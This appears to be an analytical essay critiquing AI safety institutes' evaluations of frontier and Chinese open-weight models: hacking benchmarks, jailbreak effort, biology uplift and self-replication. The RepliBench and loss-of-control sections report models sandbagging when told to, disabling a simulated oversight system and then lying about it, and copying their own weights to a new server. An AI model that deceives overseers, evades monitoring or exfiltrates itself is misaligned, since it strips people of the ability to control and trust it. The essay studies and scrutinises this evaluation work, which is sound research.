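This time the cost comparison favoured DeepSeek, whose V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. V4's cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model in the comparison because CAISI had excluded those that cost much more per token. UK AISI later found a far larger difference between V4 and Opus 4.5, which was about as good at short hacking tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices and V4 cost $0.28.

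### How to turn scores into months

CAISI measures a model's overall ability with a method based on item response theory, which comes from educational testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(δ − θ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving each domain equal weight. It then scales ability so that 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. V4 scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus had about three times the odds of solving any given task. If V4 had a 50% chance of solving a task, Opus would have about a 76% chance.

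The lag is the time between the release of an American model and the release of a Chinese model with the same ability. DeepSeek V4 came out in April 2026 and performed about as well as GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, so it was eight months behind. CAISI also fitted a straight line to each country's leading models, and the American line tended to run about eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

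A lag in months therefore depends on how fast the leaders are improving, and it can shrink even if the Chinese model comes no closer to the American ones in ability. Suppose, using invented figures, that a Chinese model is 400 points below the American line. It is eight months behind if the line rises by 50 points a month, but only five months behind if the line rises by 80.

UK AISI used a simpler method in its July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave models five attempts at each of 70 narrow hacking tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and looked for earlier closed models with similar average success rates. It also ran each model ten times on a cyber range called The Last Ones. It concluded that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months in its internal tests of models from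 January to September 2025.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) allows a direct comparison between the two institutes. The table sets its estimates beside the others. The months for GLM-5.2 in CAISI's rows are the difference between release dates.

| Institute | Model | Tests | Closest American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | GPT-5 | 8 months |
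| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Four domains | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Under 7 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |

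Both institutes found GLM-5.2's hacking ability comparable to that of Opus 4.6. The figures of "eight months" and "four to seven months" seem to disagree mostly because the first measures general ability and the second measures hacking. CAISI's overall figure fell from eight months to six, but the change is hard to interpret because CAISI had stopped testing abstract reasoning, one of V4's weak areas, by the time it tested GLM-5.2.

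UK AISI's range also slightly understates how far DeepSeek is behind. V4 did worse on The Last Ones, a network attack test, than Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and wasn't at the frontier of hacking ability even then, so V4 was more than seven months behind on that test. UK AISI treated the network attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. However, it made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

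Whether the gap is closing is less certain than its size. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) summarised CAISI's result for V4 as a growing gap, while UK AISI found a shrinking one. Both could be right, since CAISI measured general ability and UK AISI measured only hacking. But UK AISI has not published the 2025 results behind its earlier range, so outsiders can't check whether the gap shrank. A month before UK AISI's study, its official Andrew Strait said that open models might be five to seven months behind, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026).

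### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They found Kimi K3 "significantly below" the leading American models at hacking, but better than GLM-5.2.

Their main test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that covers 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each one, the model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Each task has 16 stages, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes, and the score is the share of all stages reached. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%,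 according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

Kimi scored 32% without reaching the final stage of an attack, running arbitrary code, on any of the 41 tasks. The leading American models reached that stage on 20 tasks on average. This difference matters more than the overall scores to someone who needs a working attack.

On The Last Ones, Kimi reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it six and seven times. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The institutes concluded that Kimi could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone gave it a way in.

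UK AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary because they had run only a few tests, a limitation they attributed to how Kimi was hosted. They estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, whereas they based other models' estimates on a larger and more varied set of tasks. One benchmark may not reflect overall ability, because a model could be weak at attacking a browser but good at, for example, breaking into websites.

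The American models ran with their developers' outer safeguards switched off so that refusals wouldn't hide their abilities, but the public gets versions with the safeguards on. Kimi's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks, so the practical gap for an attacker was probably smaller than the measured gap between 32% and 76%.

The institutes named Kimi and GLM-5.2 in the text but referred to the American models only as the "most cyber-capable". CAISI had named American models in its GLM-5.2 report, giving ExploitBench scores of 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Opus 4.8. The unnamed models averaged 76.2%, well above all three, so they probably included newer models. A change in the test is a less likely explanation, because GLM-5.2's score rose by only three points between the two reports.

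### Do the reports serve industrial policy?

CAISI's September 2025 report on DeepSeek gave critics good reason to suspect that politics influences how the US government presents its evaluations. Announcing it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report made it clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The 2024 reports grouped models by developer and warned that small differences might be noise, but the 2025 report compared "U.S. models" with "DeepSeek models" in nearly every finding. The treatment of jailbreaks differed even more. The 2024 blog post on Claude gave no percentages for safeguards, while CAISI's key findings in 2025 included that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests when jailbroken.

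The four American models CAISI tested all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* (2025) pointed out that CAISI had left out xAI's Grok, which others had found to generate misinformation and hateful language. The results therefore support a claim about four leading American models rather than American AI in general.

Some of the criticism went further than the evidence. *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, by the developer Eric Hartford, objected that CAISI's report offered no evidence of backdoors or surveillance in DeepSeek's weights. That is correct, and it answers people online who claimed that the weights were compromised. But CAISI's main security findings were that outsiders could hijack or jailbreak the models, which can happen without malicious code.

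*Latest open artifacts (#15)* (Lambert and Brand, 2025) compares CAISI's scores for DeepSeek with the company's own. The scores were close on three knowledge tests but differed widely on SWE-Bench Verified. CAISI has since acknowledged that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, scaffold and token limits. American models are affected too, so the gap is weak evidence of bias against DeepSeek, though a poor scaffold can hurt some models more than others.

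The later reports are harder to dismiss as propaganda. CAISI found that V4 was often cheaper than its American rival, and that public hijacking attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2. It ran GLM-5.2's mathematics tests with a prompt from Z.ai that raised the scores by 5 to 10%. GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, although it never refused when asked to build an attack as an agent. UK AISI, which has no mandate to promote American technology, reached the same conclusion as CAISI about GLM-5.2's hacking ability.

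The safeguards tests still favoured the American models in one way, because CAISI tested those models with their developers' filters on, as customers get them, but ran the Chinese models on its own servers without added filters. The unfiltered setup is realistic for people who download the models, but CAISI acknowledged that customers of Z.ai's own service might see different behaviour.

Lutnick used the first report to argue that China was far behind, while the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on the CCP, used a later one to argue that it was catching up. The committees cited CAISI's description of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far to argue for new measures against Chinese AI. They wrote that it was no longer safe to assume a six-month American lead in hacking, based partly on an unnamed American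 developer's comparison of the model's attacks to those of Mythos Preview.

The description fits Anthropic's September 2026 post, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), which found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic sells competing models, so its comparison needs independent support. If the comparison is right, an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview about four months after that model was announced, at the short end of UK AISI's range.

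CAISI also has an innocent reason for naming Chinese models. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 and ran them on its own machines, so it did not need either company's permission and could not lose access by publishing bad results. Anyone with enough hardware can repeat the public tests. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October and found it more than twice as capable of developing attack code as the previous model, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

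But open weights can't fully explain why the standalone reports cover only Chinese models. CAISI needed no permission to test American open-weight models such as gpt-oss. It has also repeatedly published scores for closed American models as comparisons, and could have put the same results in a report about GPT-5.5. CAISI does need the developer's help to test a closed model with its safeguards off, which gives it a reason to be careful with its American partners that doesn't apply to DeepSeek or Z.ai.

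## December 2025: the UK Frontier AI Trends Report

UK AISI published its first survey of the whole frontier, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, on 18 December 2025. It draws on two years of tests of more than 30 models released between 2022 and October 2025. UK AISI did not identify the model or company behind each score.

The table gives the leading models' average success rates. The biology figures are conversions from relative scores.

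| Test | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 23% (2022) | 61% |
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% |
| Software tasks of more than an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | 42% |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% |

### Biology and chemistry questions

UK AISI's private question sets cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge. It reported the models' scores relative to the human baselines of 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. By 2025 the best models were 60% above the baseline in biology. That doesn't mean 60 percentage points:

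38% × 1.6 ≈ 61%

In 2022, models scored 40% below the experts, which works out to a score of about 23%. Models first outscored the experts in biology in early 2024 and in chemistry in the third quarter of that year.

UK AISI wrote that models had "far surpassed PhD-level experts" on some of this knowledge. But its baseline group also included professionals it considered equivalent to PhDs, such as people with at least four years in biosecurity policy. Policy professionals may know little about laboratory technique, so working scientists might have scored higher than 38%. UK AISI didn't say how many of the experts came from policy.

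Human baselines also depend on how motivated the participants are. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* (Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen) reports that when the institute paid people a base rate per answer and a bonus for correct ones, some who found a question too hard typed a short wrong answer and moved on. The institute has since tried to reduce the problem by working with people it knows well, but any remaining low-effort answers would lower the baseline and make the models look better by comparison.

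The marking looks more reliable. According to Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, when a model is much more capable than earlier ones or comes from a new family, experts typically hand-mark 50 of its answers per question set. Staff then compare these marks with the automatic ones. On finished question sets, agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha is usually between 0.75 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement.

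Models did even better on questions about experiments that had gone wrong. Experts scored 44% on the biology questions of this kind, while the best models scored about 83%, which is almost 90% higher. The first model outscored the experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model that UK AISI tested could do so.

Some of these questions included photographs, such as one of bacterial colonies in a dish, and were written as if a novice were asking for help. Models did far worse than experts on these until mid-2025, when UK AISI found that one model beat the expert baseline on two of three tasks.

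Models had more trouble designing plasmids, the rings of DNA that genetic engineers use to carry genes into cells. In an easy version of the test, they received the database keys of the DNA sequences they needed and only had to fetch them, which the best models did perfectly. Scores were still rising on a harder version, where models had to work out which sequences they needed. But models struggled to design a whole plasmid, for example because they joined the pieces in the wrong order.

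UK AISI suggested that AI might cut plasmid design "from weeks to days". It published no timings to support this, and someone still has to spot when a design has its parts in the wrong order. The estimate is more plausible for a specialist who uses a model to save time than for a novice who relies on it.

### From written plans to laboratory work

To test whether models can guide someone through an experiment, UK AISI asks them to write a full protocol, meaning step-by-step laboratory instructions. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes how the protocols are scored. Experts write a rubric with levels from 0 to 10, and each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. A second language model works up the rubric and stops at the first level the protocol doesn't meet. It does this ten times, and the median is the score.

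UK AISI calls a protocol feasible if it scores five or above. A lower score means the protocol lacks something essential and would fail. In late 2024, UK AISI first saw models write feasible protocols for dual-use procedures, which have both peaceful and harmful uses.

Whether a protocol meets that threshold depends heavily on how strict the marker is. In an earlier trial on a harmless task, genetically modifying petunias, the automatic marker rated 86% of o1-preview's protocols and 61% of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's as feasible. UK AISI gave a small sample of the feasible protocols to human experts, who lowered the scores of more than 70% of them. A common reason was that the protocol didn't name the specific DNA carrier, which the rubric required. Pencharz and colleagues weren't sure that this detail mattered much for success, and they didn't say how many of the lowered scores fell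 below five.

For the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI also confirmed in a laboratory that some of the protocols were feasible. This is much better evidence than a language model's grades, but it would be stronger if UK AISI had said how many protocols it tried, how it chose them and whether any failed.

The study in which novices with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan also assessed only written plans. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a separate study of novices, found that the answers of people with AI often contained text the model had written. A written test can therefore partly measure the model's ability.

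In UK AISI's internal studies in real laboratories, novices with a model could succeed at hard tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. UK AISI gave no success rates and no comparison with people who had only the internet. The link with heavier use is weak evidence that the model helped, since determined people probably both ask more questions and succeed more often. The UK government's press release for the launch, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, went further than this evidence when it described the models as helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work "that would previously have been out of reach".

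A larger trial found much less benefit from AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous biology. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

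The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real effect. People with AI did get further, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Heavier use of the models did not clearly predict success at cell culture, the one task with enough successes to check. The models also often gave people wrong DNA sequences and materials, errors similar to the plasmid failures in UK AISI's tests.

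Both sets of findings can be true, because a 2025 model could give a novice a far better plan that the novice still lacked the skill to carry out. Newer models may close some of that gap, but the 4.7-fold odds aren't an estimate of how much more likely a novice is to make a virus.

### Hacking

The best models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in late 2023 to 50% in the third quarter of 2025. The joint reports of 2024 gave the upgraded Claude Pass@10 scores of 36% and then 46% on tasks of this level. An average of 50% over all attempts is considerably harder to reach, so the advance since then is probably larger than the scores suggest, although the set of tasks may also have changed.

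In the second quarter of 2025, a model completed an expert-level task for the first time. UK AISI didn't report how many expert tasks were in the set or how often the model succeeded, so the result could reflect anything from luck to reliable ability. The press release also misstated the level, describing the task as requiring "up to 10 years of experience", whereas UK AISI's experts have at least ten.

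UK AISI also measured the length of hacking task that a model could complete half the time. Length here means how long the task would take a human expert, in the opinion of experts who didn't necessarily do the task themselves. This length grew from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025, and doubled roughly every eight months. If it starts at *L*₀, then after *t* months it is

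*L* = *L*₀ × 2^(*t*/8)

If the length of tasks that models can manage doubles every eight months, a model that can manage six-minute tasks (an invented figure) would have successors that can manage 68-minute tasks 28 months later. UK AISI called eight months an upper bound, so progress may have been faster. In May 2026, UK AISI reported that progress had sped up.

In its summary, UK AISI described this as "Performance in some areas is doubling every eight months". That is misleading, because only the length of the tasks doubled. A 50% success rate on apprentice-level tasks can double at most once.

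Models still performed poorly on a cyber range with nine flags along the route of an attack. UK AISI published results for the first three flags, one at non-expert level and two at apprentice level. Models were getting better at finding the first flag but rarely found the other two.

UK AISI presented this as evidence that models struggled with multi-stage attacks, but the results come from testing each flag separately. Each flag takes a sequence of actions, so the tests measure some persistence, but not whether a model can continue from one flag to the next. A full attack would have been harder than these scores suggest, which makes it more striking that two models had completed a whole simulated attack by spring 2026.

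### Software and self-replication

On software tasks that would take a person more than an hour, the best models' success rate rose from under 5% in late 2023 to 42% by mid-2025. UK AISI described the tasks as well-scoped, which means they specify what to produce, unlike much professional work. The category also has no stated upper limit, so readers can't tell whether the 42% mostly reflects tasks of an hour and a half or includes day-long ones.

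Some of the progress came from scaffolds rather than models. In late 2024, the best scaffold raised the success rate on SWE-bench's programming problems by almost 40% over a basic one. A new model in a basic scaffold usually didn't match the previous model in a good one. The gap had narrowed by 2025, perhaps because the benchmark had become too easy.

A self-replicating model would copy itself to other computers and keep running there. UK AISI tests the skills this would require with RepliBench, its own benchmark of 20 evaluations, and used 11 of them for the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Some tasks require the model to pass a financial service's identity checks or buy computing power from a cloud provider. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had success rates above 60%.

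The 11 evaluations fall into four groups, and the chart published by UK AISI gives the top score in each:

- obtaining a model's weights, 80%
- obtaining computing power, 84%
- copying the model onto the new computers, 46%
- keeping lasting access to those computers, 70%

An escape would require completing all four stages in a row. If each score were a model's chance of completing that stage, and the stages were independent, the chance of completing all four would be 0.80 × 0.84 × 0.46 × 0.70, or about 22%. Even this is a high estimate, because the top scores may belong to different models and the tasks are simplified. In the real world, a model would also have to avoid detection throughout. UK AISI considered success unlikely in real conditions.

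UK AISI wrote that the models struggled with both later stages. The scores support this for copying but much less for keeping access, where the best model reached 70%. A high score would show only that a model can do these things when instructed to. UK AISI had no evidence of a model trying to copy itself unprompted. It found that some models could deliberately underperform on a test when told to, but it had not caught any doing so on their own.

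### The 40-fold rise in jailbreak effort

UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. The jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden information that was about as accurate as a similar model without safeguards would give. The time needed to find a jailbreak had changed for some models.

The main example compares two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier system, which then answered 98% of requests for help with biological misuse. For the later system, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack, which succeeded 89% of the time. UK AISI's figure of about 40 comes from dividing seven hours by ten minutes, which gives 42.

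The two times are not directly comparable, because the seven hours include the work of discovering a weakness, while the ten minutes leave out the work of whoever first discovered the public one. A known weakness that still works is a real failing, since anyone can look it up, but the comparison exaggerates how much harder the underlying defences had become to break. It also rests on one successful attack on each system, so a lucky guess or slow progress could have changed the ratio a lot.

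UK AISI also didn't say whether the same company made both systems. Another of its charts shows that an expert needed 30 minutes to find a universal biological jailbreak for one recent model and more than ten times as long for a recent model from a different company. A large part of the 40-fold difference could therefore come from differences between companies rather than progress over time.

Later accounts omitted these qualifications. The UK government's press release called the change "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between "model generations". Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* then reported that the time had increased "across multiple model generations", although the evidence covers only two models.

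UK AISI added that progress was uneven. On a single model, finding a universal jailbreak took five hours for biological requests but ten minutes for other harmful ones. Jailbreaking an open-weight model took 20 minutes. Some recent models were vulnerable to basic jailbreaks that anyone can find, and some answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

More capable models weren't reliably better at resisting attacks. UK AISI compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (*R*² = 0.097). It concluded that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into them.

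The 40-fold figure is good evidence that at least one company could make its model much harder to break in one area, but not that safeguards in general improved 40-fold. The hours experts need to find an attack may also overstate the protection, because a novice can copy a published attack in minutes. UK AISI argues more modestly that strong safeguards can delay the misuse of a new ability, which gives defenders time to prepare before cheaper models without good safeguards catch up.

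### Persuasion and emotional reliance

In experiments on political persuasion, larger models changed people's minds more, and training a model specifically to persuade had a bigger effect than making it larger. The same methods tended to make models less accurate. But in a separate experiment, people who researched political questions with AI learned as much as people who used a search engine, and were no more likely to believe false claims.

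UK AISI also surveyed 2,028 people in Britain. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction, and 4% did so every day. Most of them used general assistants such as ChatGPT rather than companionship apps.

### What the trend lines hide

UK AISI wrote that it wanted to illustrate trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers". The colour labels of May 2024 let readers follow a model from one test to the next, but the labels in this report's charts don't. A "Model A" appears in the charts on jailbreaks and on self-replication, and UK AISI doesn't indicate whether it is the same model.

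Most of the charts plot the best score so far, so their lines never fall, even if a company releases a model that is worse than its predecessor. The lines for different subjects may also reflect different models, so it's possible that no single model had the best scores in biology, hacking and software.

Choosing the best score also introduces a slight upward bias. Suppose ten models are equally good, and each model's score varies randomly between runs with a standard deviation of about three points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 4.6 points too high on average, because it is the luckiest. This bias is too small to explain a rise from 9% to 50%, but it is a reason not to read much into a small increase near the end of a line.

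The way the report dates models probably makes progress look slower than it was. UK AISI plots each model at its original release date, but it tested later, updated versions of some models from before 2025, so scores for the early period are somewhat too high.

UK AISI withheld the details of its most dangerous tests to prevent misuse. That is reasonable for questions about viruses, but it doesn't explain the missing names. UK AISI also estimated that open models lag four to eight months behind closed ones, using scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and from METR. Preventing misuse doesn't explain why it relied on this outside data when it had its own results on hacking.

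UK AISI also asked readers not to treat the trends as a forecast, though it is hard to read a doubling time as anything else. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it said that the trends might not continue, but that people should take seriously the possibility that they will. The government said in its press release that the findings were not an assessment of current real-world risks. However, the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists informing policy decisions among their uses. Ministers who use the findings that way will have to judge for themselves how test scores relate to real-world risk.

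Even so, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* was a considerable advance on UK AISI's earlier publications. Apart from the petunia trial, the institute had published no biology scores since May 2024. The new report gave human baselines, dates and several kinds of test, from short questions to written protocols. In the earlier reports, the same model's score could shift by ten points from one month to the next for no stated reason, but a shift of that size matters much less in the new report's long series, where the trend covers 40 or 50 points.

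Results without model names are nearly as useful as labelled ones for tracking how fast AI is improving at hacking, but they are almost useless for deciding which company's model to trust or for a researcher who wants to check a score.

UK AISI promised regular editions of the report, but its list of publications showed no second edition by late November 2026. It has instead updated some findings in separate posts, mainly on hacking, and it named the models in several of them. Its 2026 posts on biology cover other subjects, such as specialised protein models, so the December 2025 report still contains its latest published question scores and protocol results.

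## The International AI Safety Report on dangerous capabilities

The *International AI Safety Report* reviews other people's published research and involves no tests of its own, unlike UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on that institute's own tests. Independent experts led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, write the report under a mandate from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. UK AISI supports the report and provided nine of the 14 people in the secretariat for the latest edition. The others came from Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec.

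The series has five parts so far:

- an interim report for the Seoul summit of May 2024, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024)
- the first full edition, from January 2025, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025)
- an update on capabilities and risks from October 2025, *First Key Update* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025)
- an update on safeguards from November 2025, *Second Key Update* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025)
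- the second full edition, from February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), which still seems to be the latest

### Writers, reviewers and governments

More than 30 people write the report. Outside specialists read early drafts, and a later draft goes to senior researchers, civil society groups, companies and an advisory panel nominated by governments. The writers then decide which comments to act on, and Bengio has final responsibility. Governments can therefore object to a sentence but can't veto it. The report doesn't recommend policies.

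Companies whose models the report discusses also comment on its drafts. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the 2026 edition. Zhipu, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, reviewed the January 2025 edition, but the 2026 edition lists no Chinese developer among its reviewers.

The US government is no longer on the advisory panel. Saif Khan of the Commerce Department, which houses the American institute, was a member for the interim report and the January 2025 edition. The panel for the 2026 edition had nominees from the 29 other countries previously represented, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. Both updates of late 2025 still mention 30 countries, so the US may have left after November, or the number may be out of date. The American government doesn't appear to have said publicly whether it objected to the content or had some other reason for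 its absence. American academics still write and advise, so the change affects the report's political backing more than its expertise.

### What each edition concluded

The table covers the three risks closest to the institutes' own tests. The November 2025 update has no column because it is about safeguards. The January 2025 column uses a late note in which Bengio updated that edition after OpenAI announced its o3 model.

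| | May 2024 | January 2025 (Bengio's note) | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Risk "could emerge"; researchers dispute how likely it is | Progress in science has already produced more evidence of risk | Models could soon help people develop biological weapons; evidence "limited and contested" | Models match or beat experts on many knowledge tests; effect on real risk very uncertain |
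| Cyber-attacks | Risk "could emerge"; researchers dispute how likely it is | Progress in programming has already produced more evidence of risk | AI helps both attackers and defenders; models still weak at complete attacks | "Strong evidence" that criminals and states use AI; no fully autonomous attack reported |
| Loss of control | Risk "could emerge"; researchers dispute how likely it is | o3's results are relevant, but their implications are unknown | Some models can detect tests; evidence mostly from laboratories | Current models lack the necessary abilities; they now regularly recognise tests |

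The International AI Safety Report came to describe what models can do with much more confidence, but cyber-attacks were the only area where it came to report with similar confidence that people were using those abilities to cause harm.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The October 2025 update cited, among other evidence, a test of troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures in which models beat 94% of the experts who took it. Bengio and colleagues also noted that many studies in the field lacked peer review or independent replication.

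By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had few doubts about models' knowledge of biological and chemical weapons. They were unsure how much that knowledge would help someone make a weapon, which also takes equipment, restricted materials and practical skill. Researchers can rarely test this directly, because national security laws and the treaties on these weapons limit what they may do or publish. Instead, they use harmless tasks as substitutes, such as making a medicine or growing low-risk bacteria.

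The main new evidence in the International AI Safety Report was an Anthropic uplift study, in which models without safeguards helped people substantially more than the internet alone on tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies, which had few participants and used weaker models, had found small effects or none. The report cites the same Anthropic document for the company's decision to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4. It also says that larger studies would have to confirm such results. The 2026 trial by Hong and colleagues did not confirm them for laboratory work, so this caution looks justified.

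The edition's chart of progress on biology and chemistry tests also uses companies' own scores, taken from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google documents. UK AISI could have provided an independent check, but it had withheld its biology findings on the named models of 2024. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out too late to be included, because the edition uses evidence published before December 2025.

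The 2026 edition lists as a key development that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI had no definitive evidence that their models were dangerous, but they added the safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. This is good evidence that the companies took the risk seriously. It is weaker evidence of how dangerous the models were, because a company with poor tests would also be unable to rule the danger out.

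The November 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues gives the same explanation for all three companies' decisions, that testing could not rule out misuse. This makes the decisions look more alike than they were, because Google DeepMind's reason was slightly different. Its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had set off an early-warning alert under the company's own policy.

The International AI Safety Report also covers specialised biological tools, such as models that design proteins. One study it cites found a high potential for misuse in 23% of the best-performing tools, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another study found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 tools. Most novices would struggle to use such a tool without help. Developers are lowering that barrier by adding chat interfaces, though the report found little research on how much difference this makes.

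### Cyber-attacks

In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues cited a forecast from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that AI would "almost certainly" (defined as a probability of 95 to 100%) make cyber-attacks more effective by 2027. Four months later, they wrote that there was strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups were already using AI in their attacks.

Much of that evidence comes from AI companies' reports about their own users. The International AI Safety Report marks company sources with an asterisk, including all four of its references for the use of AI by state-linked groups. Companies are well placed to see this kind of misuse, but outsiders can't easily check their accounts. In one case from November 2025, a developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of an intrusion, with people involved only at critical decisions.

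Recorded attacks had increased, but Bengio and colleagues did not conclude that AI had made attacks more frequent or more severe overall. Better detection could also explain part of the rise.

The February 2026 summary is misleading about one result. It says an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". The agent was competing in a contest run by DARPA, an American defence research agency, and according to the main text the 77% refers to vulnerabilities that the organisers had added. The agent also found some unintended vulnerabilities, which the percentage doesn't include. The cyber chapter's summary adds that the result put the agent in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams. That doesn't fit a final in which the competitors used AI systems, so the report probably confuses two competitions.

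The International AI Safety Report charts progress in hacking using four benchmarks, including Cybench, and none of UK AISI's private tasks. It warned that such scores could be too high or too low. Outside testers had reportedly used better scaffolds to get better performance from some models than pre-release tests had.

The International AI Safety Report's most cautious conclusion was about autonomy. Models couldn't reliably carry out long attacks, and nobody had reported a real attack that an AI system conducted from start to finish on its own. Within months, models were completing long simulated attacks in UK AISI's tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #79* that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into companies from internal environments that were supposed to be secure.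 Although these agents were running inside AI companies rather than being used by criminals, the break-ins showed that the limits on autonomy described in February no longer held.

### Loss of control

The International AI Safety Report uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be impossible or extremely costly. For this to happen, a system would have to be able to undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and have enough access, for example to cloud computers or bank accounts, to do damage.

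In the February 2026 International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, but they were much less definite about future systems. Some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others take human extinction seriously as a possible outcome. The report attributes this disagreement to different expectations about how capable future systems will be, how they will behave and where people will use them.

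The evidence came mostly from experiments designed to provoke bad behaviour. In one, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it. In another, a model copied what it had been told were its own weights to a new server. Such experiments show that a model can do these things under certain conditions, but not how often it would do them in ordinary use.

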